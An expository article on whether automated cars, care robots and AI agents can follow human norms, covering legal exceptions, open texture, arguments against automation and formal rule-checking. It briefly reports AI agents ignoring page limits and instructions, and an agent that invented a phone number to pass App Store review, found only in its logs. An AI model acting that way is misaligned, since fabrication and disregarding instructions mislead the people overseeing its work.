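# Limits of autonomous systems that must follow human norms in open-ended activities

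## What following a norm asks of a machine

People at work pursue goals while following norms. A norm is a written or unwritten standard by which a community judges whether behaviour is acceptable and responds to breaches. A nurse bringing medicine knocks before coming in, and a ship's officer heading for port gives way to vessels that have priority. Machines that now do parts of this work include automated driving systems (the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver), robots in hospitals and care homes, and AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal that a user sets. How far such systems can follow human norms depends partly on engineering and partly on what norms are.

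### A car behind a lorry

A car in Britain comes up behind a lorry that has broken down on a two-way road. The car's passenger wants to get home. Two white lines run along the middle of the road, and the one nearer the car is solid. A paragraph of *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* requires the driver to keep the solid line on the vehicle's right-hand side, but allows the driver to cross it to pass a stationary vehicle if crossing is both safe and necessary.

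Some of the norms are unwritten. The drivers behind expect the car to go round the lorry before long, and will hoot if it doesn't. Oncoming drivers expect not to have to brake for the car. The lorry's driver, crouching by a wheel, expects it to leave plenty of room. The hoot is a sanction, a response that enforces a norm. Sanctions range from a frown or exclusion to a fine.

The centre-line rule is defeasible, meaning that it holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. A driver who lawfully passes a broken-down lorry does not disprove the rule in the way that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. Reading rules one at a time is therefore risky, because an exception may appear elsewhere. Rule 165 of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, forbids overtaking across the solid line and adds only a pointer to Rule 129 (*Using the road 159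 to 203*). The permission to pass a stationary vehicle "provided the road is clear" is in a different section, *Lines and lane markings on the road*. If programmers coded Rule 165 but overlooked the pointer, their car would wait behind the lorry until it was moved.

Developers may not be able to code every exception to a rule. The regulations list eight purposes for which a driver may cross a solid white line, among them passing a bicycle, a horse or a working road-maintenance vehicle that is moving at 10 mph or less. A tractor at 8 mph is not on the list, unless a court were to stretch the item about circumstances outside the driver's control. In July 2020 the government had to add a new kind of slow vehicle, electric scooters in official trials, to the English version. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart held that nobody can list all of a legal rule's exceptions, a claim Holton examines in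 *The Exception Proves the Rule*. The scooter amendment is the kind of change Hart's claim would predict, though it doesn't prove him right.

A rule's words can leave it unclear whether they cover some unforeseen cases, a feature called open texture. The word "stationary" clearly covers a broken-down lorry, but it is less clear whether it covers one that has stopped at the end of a traffic jam or is creeping forward a metre at a time. The standard example of open texture is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which Hart and Lon Fuller debated in 1958. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Hart thought rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. Fuller replied with the counterexample of a military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a memorial, and insisted that a rule's language alone never settles any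 case. If Hart is right, programmers can code the core and handle the penumbra another way, but on Fuller's view even the easy cases depend on understanding what the rule is for.

Sometimes a norm has no exception that fits the situation. A columnist in the Bainbridge Review, a local newspaper in Washington State, observed that the state's no-passing zones, read literally, have no exception for obstructions. If a pinball machine falls off the pickup in front, a driver following the literal rule must stay in the lane, even though good sense calls for driving around the machine if nothing is coming. This is a norm conflict, in which two norms that both apply require different actions. The columnist thought swerving was reasonable, and most drivers would presumably agree.

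Driving is an open-ended activity because nobody can list beforehand all the situations that could arise or everything that counts as doing it well. The same is true of looking after a patient. In chess, by contrast, the rules fix every legal move and define a win.

### Four abilities that can fail separately

Suppose the car has no human driver and stays stopped behind the lorry. Any of four abilities may have failed, and the car would look the same from outside in each case, so engineers who want to fix the problem need to find out which one it was. The system may lack knowledge of the norm, because the exception for stationary vehicles was never included. It may contain the exception but have failed to detect that it applied, because the software classed the lorry as queuing traffic. It may have ranked its options badly, with so heavy a penalty on touching a solid line that waiting for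 ever scored better. Or it may have ranked passing above waiting but been unable to act on the ranking, because its steering software produced no usable path round the lorry's open door.

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) divide moral competence differently, into a system of norms, moral cognition and affect, decision and action, and communication. Their scheme is useful for working out what a moral robot would need. When tracing a failure, though, it helps to separate decision from action, because a system can decide well and still do the wrong thing.

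A machine can be said to "know" a norm if the norm is available, in some form, to the process that selects its actions. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, an action in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough demand that others follow it. The second condition separates norms from habits. For example, queuing for coffee is a norm because people demand it of each other, while putting milk in the coffee is only a habit, even though many people do it.

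Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might uphold some norm without ever having to punish a breach. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) include them in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, where a behaviour is normative when it is encouraged by a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval shared widely among strangers. The difference matters for machines that learn norms by watching for sanctions, an approach with its own line of experiments. Such machines will learn the norms people still quarrel over but may miss those everybody already follows.

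Knowing a norm is of little use without recognising when it applies. Hart made this point about people in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing that law works only because most people can recognise particular acts and circumstances as instances of general classes. Malle and colleagues asked people which norms held in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named belonged to one scene only. This was initial research, and the figure is probably too high, because people who picture a library mention silence but not the ban on hitting others, which holds everywhere. Even so, a short list of universal rules would clearly omit most norms.

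Comparing every possible action with every norm is infeasible because the number of comparisons grows too quickly. Malle and colleagues describe two other ways for a machine to find the right norms. It can use enough features to identify its context and then retrieve the norms for that context. Or it can let single features (a chair, a stranger's phone, someone giving a speech) each trigger their own norms, and rely on the right features occurring together. In 2019 they judged that artificial agents could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role. That judgement is now dated, since current models can describe many such scenes when asked. It is less certain that they will bring up the right norm unasked in the middle of another task.

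Ranking requires finer distinctions than allowed and not allowed. English terms of disapproval range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues found in preliminary work that people largely agree on their order. The researchers propose writing a norm as D(A, C), a value between 0 and 1 for action A in context C, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. A confidence interval around the value expresses how prevalent the norm is. On an open road, crossing the solid line would have a value near 0. If a lorry has stopped ahead and the other lane is clear, the law permits crossing but doesn't require it, which alone would raise the value to 0.5. The queue behind would raise it further. When norms conflict, the agent chooses the action whose breaches are least serious in total. This method only compares norms with each other, so somebody must separately choose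 how long a passenger should sit in a stationary car for the sake of a norm.

The ability to act on a decision is the easiest to take for granted. A car can rightly decide to pass the lorry, pull out, lose sight of the oncoming lane behind the trailer, and stop astride the line. That is worse than if it had stayed where it was. Similarly, a software agent may rank actions correctly when a user asks and then, halfway through a long task, take the one it ranked last.

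### Three ways norms reach a machine

Engineers write norms into a coded planner. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in a car. The planner takes in the road, the signs and the other road users, predicts what those users will do, and uses optimisation to choose the best path for roughly the next ten seconds. A norm enters the calculation either as a hard constraint, which no acceptable path may break, or as a penalty, which the planner keeps as low as it can. Engineers must first turn vague words into numbers. For example, American model traffic law requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, which the planner needs in metres.

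D'Amato and colleagues also give the planner an order of priority. Care for each road user comes first. The system may break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it and the breach endangers nobody else. Otherwise it obeys explicit rules to the letter, including speed limits, even when human drivers don't. Where a rule's wording calls for judgement, the system may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk stays reasonable. Their example is similar to the lorry case. Where the law allows drivers to cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, developers may program the car to treat a double-parked vehicle as one.

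The main advantage of this approach is that a person can find the rule in the code and change it, so when a legislature amends the law, developers can amend the cars. But people have to make the judgements beforehand, and the planner receives only the results. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Texas court which held that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a straying cyclist, and they infer that pedestrians and other fallen objects would count as well. That inference seems right, but the planner didn't make it. In their abstract, they call the whole job "simply a matter of translating" principles into engineering requirements. In their introduction, they more accurately call the translation from precedent to algorithm far from trivial.

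A second kind of system learns from human behaviour. Malle and colleagues discuss one such method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes what people do and the rewards and punishments they receive, then infers what values would explain their conduct. A system that learns this way can pick up norms that no one could write down. Leibo and colleagues call these implicit norms and give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. How much room to leave a man crouching by a lorry is surely another example.

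Behaviour is ambiguous evidence of norms. At the beach on a hot day, people eat ice cream and queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because obeying one typically involves no visible action. An algorithm that watches a classroom may conclude that the teacher is breaking the rules, because the teacher behaves unlike everyone else there. A system that copies drivers will copy their speeding as well as their courtesy. Malle and colleagues add that a system that has learned only how to behave has no representation of the norms behind the behaviour, so it cannot recognise when two norms conflict or explain its choice.

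That last criticism has less force against language-model agents, in which a model trained on vast amounts of human text chooses the actions. Such a model encounters norms in its training text, in the further training that developers use to shape its responses, and in the instructions that come with a task. It can state a norm and discuss a conflict between two of them. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the change with a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. In 2016 safety researchers treated this as a hard problem because they assumed that designers would have to specify every common-sense constraint in a formula for the robot to maximise. A language model has already learned the difference between a wrapper and a phone, and a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

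This argument is strong on knowing and partly addresses noticing, but it leaves ranking and acting more open. Leibo and colleagues themselves expect failures in which the system abandons its assigned role, such as when a user talks it out of its instructions.

Malle and colleagues recommended that designers combine these routes by giving a robot an initial set of norms chosen for its role, then letting it learn from instruction, observation and disapproval, and having it ask when in doubt.

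### Narrower domains, distant helpers and higher stakes

Developers can also make the task smaller. The operational design domain of an automated system is the set of places, times and conditions in which it is designed to work, such as certain city streets in dry weather. Malle and colleagues similarly point out that a robot that only clears tables in a cafeteria meets few contexts, and its makers can supply reliable clues to each. Limiting where a system goes does less to limit what happens there, though, since lorries break down even on mapped streets in fine weather.

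When the software cannot settle a case, it can rely on remote assistance, in which a distant human answers questions or gives advice while the automated vehicle continues to drive itself. D'Amato and colleagues allow for such human input where a rule needs interpretation. The human can supply missing knowledge and correct a bad ranking, but cannot so easily make up for a failure to detect a problem, because something has to prompt the call. A timer can prompt it when the car is stuck behind the lorry, but not when the car has misinterpreted a situation and drives through it at normal speed.

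All of this matters more in safety-critical roles, where a mistake can injure or kill. Grave breaches in such roles are rare, which makes them hard to study. A driving system that commits one every million kilometres, on average, has about a 90% chance of completing a 100,000-kilometre trial without any, leaving the fault undetected. Rarity also makes prohibitions harder to learn. Malle and colleagues point out that an agent that learns from disapproval discovers a prohibition only when it commits or witnesses a breach, and that people voice disapproval less often in communities where nearly everyone complies. A robot on a hospital ward should not have to learn by trial and error what it must not do. A care robot that gives the wrong dose may be unable to reverse it, whereas an office agent that books the wrong room can cancel the booking.

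A robot that did all this would not necessarily be good, because the norms it followed might be unjust. Leibo and colleagues accept that their own theory has this problem, and note that slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson reserves the word "morality" for objective norms, which no population need hold and by which a particular society's norms may be wrong. The problem also exists today. Leibo and colleagues cite research which found that coworkers ask women more often than men to take on necessary but unrewarding tasks, and that women more often agree. An office agent that learned from such a workplace whom to ask to take the minutes would tend to ask a woman, which would be correct under the local norm.

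## Arguments that some human activities cannot be automated

Engineers could in principle improve every ability that norm-following requires, but several authors argue that these improvements will never be enough to automate some activities, or that people should stay involved even if they are. These arguments have different consequences. If no machine could ever do a task, waiting for better machines is pointless. If machines can do it but are unreliable, testers can measure the failures and engineers can reduce them. If people have their own reasons to take part, those reasons would remain even if a machine did the task perfectly.

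### Greetings and salutes

A soldier salutes in the same way every time, but a nurse who greeted a frightened child, a colleague and a new widower with the same words and smile would seem odd or unkind. In *The Shape of Actions*, the sociologist Collins and the philosopher Kusch (1998) base a theory of what machines can do on this difference. They call actions "mimeomorphic" if people try to do them in the same way each time, such as swinging a golf club. "Polimorphic" actions, such as writing a love letter, vary with the social setting, and members of the community expect them to. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) uses the salute and the greeting to explain the distinction. Repeating the movement repeats the salute, but people may take a greeting repeated in the wrong setting as a joke or as hostility.

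The argument against automation goes like this:

1. The right form of a polimorphic action depends on the social setting, so copying what somebody did in one setting will often be wrong in another.
2. People learn to find the right form through socialisation, which means living among the members of a group and absorbing its ways.
3. Machines do not go through socialisation.
4. Therefore machines can mimic mimeomorphic actions but not polimorphic ones.

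Driving combines mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. DevelopSense, a software tester's blog, points out that changing gear is mimeomorphic, and that most North American drivers leave it to an automatic gearbox. Merging into traffic is polimorphic, and so is knowing when to break the letter of a traffic law while keeping to its spirit, for example to steer around a fallen pinball machine. Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides cycling similarly. Balancing is a bodily skill that riders have but can't describe, while riding in traffic draws on knowledge that belongs to the whole society.

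That knowledge differs from place to place. According to DevelopSense's account of Collins's work, British and North American drivers rely on each other to follow the rules and get furious at those who don't, while drivers in China and India expect unpredictable behaviour and take it calmly. A Chinese driver commented under the post that other people's rule-breaking upset them all the time. Sociologists can also misjudge the norms of a community they don't belong to, which lends some support to their point about socialisation.

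The premise about settings draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life, to which Collins traces his thinking in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012, thinking this is the same way of going on. The teacher can offer a further rule for interpreting "add 2", but the pupil could misunderstand that rule too. 1002 is the right answer because of a practice that people share, and no rule can replace that practice. The word "stationary" in a traffic regulation presents the same difficulty, since any definition uses other words that a driver must also know how to apply.

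Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that experts can't say what rules they follow, if they follow any, so nobody can write those rules into a machine, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How*. Lucy Suchman made a related point in 1987. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) credits her with the view that meaningful action comes from continuing engagement with a particular situation, not from carrying out a complete plan.

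Dreyfus's record is a reason to be cautious about claims that an activity cannot be automated. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. Dreyfus thought grandmasters saw the board as a whole, in a way they couldn't fully explain, while programs searched a tree of moves and replies that soon grew too large for any computer. But computers were able to beat everybody without seeing the board as grandmasters do, by searching only a little further ahead and estimating the strength of the positions reached.

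The argument about polimorphic actions has the same gap. People learn to greet each other through socialisation, but it doesn't follow that nothing else would work. Collins fairly answers that social settings, unlike chess, have no fixed rules. A chess program can also play millions of games against itself and determine who won each one, while only the group can tell a newcomer whether a greeting was right.

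Language models are a stronger challenge to the premise that machines do not go through socialisation, and Collins concedes much of the point. He aimed his earlier criticism at programs whose rules came from interviews with experts. He now writes that language models go through something much closer to human socialisation, because they absorb a society's language and can keep up as it changes. But he thinks they still lack primary socialisation, the early upbringing in a family that gives a child its moral understanding. Developers instead correct the model afterwards. As evidence, he describes asking ChatGPT who he was. Of the six books it listed under his name, one had a faulty title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered titles of other people's books.

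That test is about three years old, and a single fabricated list is weak evidence about upbringing. More important, Collins allows that models might acquire the equivalent of primary socialisation if they came to understand speech and recognise objects well enough. He had already limited his claim in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, where he described collective knowledge as knowledge that nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee" and accepted that some genius might explain the social tomorrow.

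Collins and Thorne make the most useful version of the argument today. They argue that language models learn from what people have written, while much expert judgement, especially about new matters, exists only in conversation within closed groups. They describe a survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, with clear figures, but they chose not to follow it up because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and the style seemed wrong in ways they had learned to recognise from years of talking with colleagues.

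Hospital wards and ships' bridges surely have knowledge of this kind. Everyone on the night shift may know not to wake a certain patient before nine, whatever the chart says. A model trained on every published nursing guideline would still lack this information. But a hospital could give the system audio of shift handovers, though this would reduce privacy, so the obstacle is access to the information. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect machines to be unreliable with norms that are local, recent and passed on by speech. Collins and Thorne describe themselves as "analysts not prophets", and the argument doesn't establish that machines could never learn such norms.

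An example that Collins takes from baking suggests how people and machines could divide work. Machines can do much of what a master baker does but can't judge how far a finished loaf may fall short of the ideal, so a person would set the standard while machines did most of the labour. Not every failure has a social cause, though. *Ways of going on*, an analysis of medical skill, warns against confusing actions that need socialisation with those that are merely too complicated physically to mechanise. Better hands would help a robot that fumbles with a bandage, but not one that changes the bandage neatly in front of the patient's visitors, because that failure is social.

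### A gamble whose average rises while most players lose

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a much stronger conclusion. They hold that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is mathematically impossible. They first argued this in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which came out in 2022 and in a second edition in 2025. Their paper of October 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restates the case and answers critics. It can be set out in five steps:

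1. People and their surroundings are complex systems, which evolve, depend on context and have no fixed set of possible states.
2. Complex systems behave non-ergodically.
3. A machine that learns from data has assured performance only if the cases it meets later come from the same distribution as its training data.
4. With a non-ergodic system, they never do.
5. Therefore no machine can match human intelligence in open-ended surroundings.

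A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each. Formally, the average of a quantity X(t) over a time T approaches its expected value E[X] as T grows. A process is non-ergodic if the long-run average along a single history either doesn't exist or can differ from E[X], so what one observes depends on where that history began and what has happened in it.

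Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the economics literature. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the mean after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence, and only about one player in seven finishes with more than £100.

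A hospital that buys a robot because it does well on average across all patients may be misled, since that average may be a poor predictor of how the robot will do with one patient over a year.

It differs, however, from a change of distribution, which Landgrebe and Smith need for their step about training data. In the gamble the odds never change, so a learner that watched a thousand rounds would estimate the chances and the multipliers well, and those estimates would still hold in the next thousand. The distribution of wealth spreads out over time, but anyone who knows the odds can calculate how.

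An even simpler example shows that a trained system can do well on a non-ergodic process. Suppose one of two coins is picked at random and tossed forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average across all possible histories is 50% heads, but no single history settles at 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. A system trained on many such histories would do well on new ones because it could infer which coin was being tossed after a few tosses. A care robot does something similar when it learns about a particular patient. Conversely, a town's weather might be ergodic over the decades, but a self-driving car trained there in July would still meet unfamiliar conditions in January.

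A player can also do well despite non-ergodicity, for example by staking only a quarter of their wealth in each round. A win then multiplies total wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. A win and a loss together multiply it by 1.0125, so the typical player's wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. After 50 wins and 50 losses, £100 has become about £186. No other fixed share does better. The player needs only the odds, which they can learn from past rounds, and a strategy that suits a single history.

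Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this kind of reply. They say that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, and they connect regularity with recurrent patterns, which they say such systems lack. They may be right that a ward is less regular than a gamble. But their argument then rests on a lack of recurring patterns rather than on non-ergodicity, and that lack needs its own evidence for each activity. Traffic, for example, has plenty of recurring patterns, such as drivers going round a lorry that has broken down. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and they give language models' mostly correct syntax as an example. Testing is then needed to find out whether a partial model is good enough for a particular job.

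Landgrebe and Smith are right that a model's performance is not assured when later cases come from a different distribution than its training examples, because training makes the model's average error small only on those examples. This is a strong reason to distrust a good test record when conditions change, but it doesn't show that the model will fail. People also learn from a past that the future doesn't match. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. So non-ergodicity alone can't make every learner fail. The dispute is over whether the brain does something that no mathematical model could do.

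Critics have offered two reasons to think a model could perform such activities. One is a group of theorems from around 1990 showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorems establish only that such a network exists, not that training on limited data would find it, and that the theorems assume a fixed function.

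One argument from physics for the possibility of automating human activities is that if the brain is a physical system, and a computer can simulate any finite physical system, then a computer can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle about simulation is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles involved. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. But a nurse can't predict an open environment either, and an exact simulation of her would cope as well as she does. They are surely right about the measurements, at least for the foreseeable future, but a driverless car can drive acceptably without a copy of anyone's brain. Chess computers already succeed using methods different from those of human players.

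Landgrebe and Smith criticise the tests whose scores many people would cite against their theory, above all SWE-bench, which requires a model to fix real problems in public software. Leading systems scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith don't mention that these problems have opposite effects on scores, since memorised solutions make a model look better than it is and a test that rejects correct answers makes it look worse.

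They also cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to prevent memorising, on which leading models scored only about 23% when it was released in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

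Such figures need careful interpretation, because METR's best-known measure counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that this ignores reliability, and half is too low a success rate for work such as navigating a ship. Still, the trend is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that models will fail on tests made from unseen material. They grant that flawed benchmarks don't prove their thesis, and that models have made modest progress on tests that resist memorising. They also describe language models as very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output, which is a reasonable claim about unreliability.

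### Goals that people discover on the way

Fourati and colleagues, AI researchers in Germany, argue that people would still have a part to play in some activities even if machines could one day do everything well. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop. After looking at several attempts, the user realises that they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. A better picture of the modern shop would not have helped, because the user's standard of success had changed.

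The argument has four steps:

1. In some activities people don't fully know what would count as success when they begin.
2. They work it out by making, seeing and comparing attempts, and what they settle on depends partly on which attempts they saw.
3. A machine that worked alone would leave out the process that forms the goal.
4. Therefore a person must take part, however capable the machine is.

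Fourati and colleagues write the goal after round t as G_t. In ordinary optimisation, the goal stays at G_0 while the output improves. In their model, the next goal is G_(t+1) = Φ(H_t), where H_t is the whole history of the exchange, including drafts, comments and comparisons, and Φ is whatever process turns that history into a new goal. Two people who start with the same goal may therefore finish with different ones. To test this, the researchers suggest following experts as they design a chart with an AI assistant to see whether the experts' criteria shift, but they haven't yet run such a study.

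The argument is stronger when less of the goal exists at the start. A researcher may know the main point of a paper but struggle to put it into words, and a better system could guess it. A designer who starts out wanting a minimalist look, but decides after seeing the alternatives that accessibility matters more, has formed a new standard. Fourati and colleagues rely mainly on examples like the designer's. They accept that machines can largely take over work whose goal is already clear, such as transcribing speech or formatting references, and the routine stages of a project once its goal has settled.

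The goal of care is often unclear at the start, unlike that of most taxi rides, where the passenger knows the address. Someone who has just started using a wheelchair may need weeks of trying things before they know what a good day looks like, so nobody can write it into a care plan beforehand.

One objection is that a very good system could predict where the person will end up and show the neighbourhood café straight away. Fourati and colleagues reply that the user might turn it down without first making the comparisons that would have made it appealing. They add that errors build up over a long exchange. A system with a 90% chance of predicting each turn correctly would get 20 turns in a row right only about 12% of the time. However, the system only has to arrive at something the person will accept, which doesn't require predicting every turn.

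The objection is harder to answer if the system also explains persuasively why the café is the better choice. Fourati and colleagues respond that the explanation would then form the goal, so the joint process would still take place, compressed into one exchange. This keeps their thesis true but makes it much weaker, because a person who only reads a paragraph and agrees has barely taken part. The researchers acknowledge the danger, warning that systems may steer people's goals while undermining their ability to notice or resist, and that many users may drift towards the same few options because those are the ones the system presents.

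The argument applies only to the person whose goal the activity serves, such as the patient, the passenger or the client. It does not show that the nurse or the driver must be human. Fourati and colleagues argue separately for keeping people involved on grounds of responsibility. A physician may need to review a treatment that an AI system recommends because the physician remains accountable for the decision. The responsibility argument would hold even if the system never made a mistake, but only as long as society wants a person to be answerable.

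Norms themselves may be unfinished goals of this kind. Fourati and colleagues say that their account extends to groups whose members work out a shared aim together. When delivery robots first appear on a pavement, people haven't settled who should step aside. They work it out by grumbling, stepping round the robots or blocking them, and a robot can't look up the answer because the community hasn't reached it yet. Human participation is necessary here only because a norm is a community's standard, and the robot could still follow the norm once it existed.

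### Work that a machine can check and work that it cannot

Some researchers reject claims that automating certain activities is impossible, but still see a large difference between kinds of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of that transformation. They also criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, giving resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

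Their main evidence is an experiment in which all three took part. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on the six-point scale that conferences use. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

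The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The questions were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers, which counts against Landgrebe and Smith's view that success comes from leaked test material. The agents' failures were in judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers, including some the agents ran themselves, identified many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

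Some of the failures were simple rule violations. The conference allowed nine pages and the agents were told to respect the limit, but both papers ran to a tenth page, which would have been enough for rejection without review. The agents also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. Following these instructions didn't require socialisation or a subtle sense of context. The agents clearly didn't lack knowledge of the norm, which is one of the four abilities that can fail separately.

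Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. Another run with a different model and different software produced nearly all the same failures, but newer models have since appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test them.

METR's November results support a similar conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks come from AI research, so the results are only indirect evidence about nursing or navigation.

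A likely cause of this gap is the way developers train models. *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* (The Decoder) reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each answer automatically. Tests can check code this way, so a model can practise on millions of examples. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) observes that in ordinary workplaces, goals may change during a project and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. Compliance with many norms is similarly hard to check. A tactless greeting on a ward may draw a frown that nobody records, or a complaint three months later, and neither is much use for training. If this explanation is right, the gap should narrow wherever developers find better ways to supply feedback, so the gap is a poor basis for saying that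 machines will never do such work.

Difficulty in checking compliance can't be the whole explanation, because a page limit is very easy to check. An agent may also reach a verifiable goal by means that people would not accept. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with only one, avoidable human intervention. The agent made up a phone number for the review process. The app's publication proved that the agent had done the task, but the researchers discovered the false number only when they read its logs.

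## Attempts to write human rules in a form machines can check

A program can check whether a research paper meets a conference's page limit by counting its pages. But before a program can check whether a car has kept a safe distance, somebody must define "safe" in metres. For more than a decade, engineers and legal scholars have been rewriting traffic rules as formulas that a computer can test against a vehicle's movements. A car's planning software can use these formulas to reject an unlawful manoeuvre before the car makes it, and an investigator can apply the same formulas to a recorded drive.

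### From a paragraph of law to a formula

Under Germany's road traffic regulations, drivers must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) shows how to write this rule as a formula.

Writing a rule in a form machines can check begins with predicates, which are statements a computer can evaluate as true or false from measurements at a given moment. A rule about following distance needs one predicate that is true when another vehicle is ahead in the lane, and another that is true when the gap to that vehicle exceeds a threshold.

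The threshold comes from physics. A car that travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes at rate b covers a distance of vt + v²/2b before it stops. A vehicle ahead that travels at speed u and brakes at rate c covers u²/2c. The car behind stops in time if the gap is larger than the difference:

d = vt + v²/2b − u²/2c

Lin and colleagues give their automated car a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and a braking rate of 6 m/s². Suppose the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and both are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The automated car would cover 8 metres while reacting and 33.3 while braking, and the vehicle ahead would cover 25, so the gap must be more than 16.3 metres. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would need 38.3 metres.

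Much of the rule's meaning now depends on these numbers. If the vehicle ahead could brake at 10 m/s², the automated car would need a gap of 21.3 metres instead of 16.3. The law uses only the word "suddenly", so the engineers decide how sudden a stop to allow for. The formal version also omits the word "generally".

The last ingredient is temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. "Always" means that a statement holds at every moment, and "eventually" means that it holds at some moment. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives the examples "always stay in lane" and "eventually turn left". "Until" links two statements, and means that one must keep holding up to the moment when the other becomes true. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea contain a rule of this form: a ship that overtakes another must keep clear of it until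 finally past and clear. The German rule needs only "always":

always (a vehicle is ahead → the gap to it is larger than d)

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well".

A true-or-false result doesn't help a planner much when every available path is imperfect, so engineers also calculate by how much a path satisfies or breaks a formula. For "always", the usual score is the smallest margin at any moment. Suppose a car must always keep a gap of at least 16.3 metres, and it measures gaps of 20, 18, 15 and 17 metres. The margins are 3.7, 1.7, −1.3 and 0.7, so the score is −1.3, which means the car broke the rule by 1.3 metres. For "eventually", the score is the largest margin.

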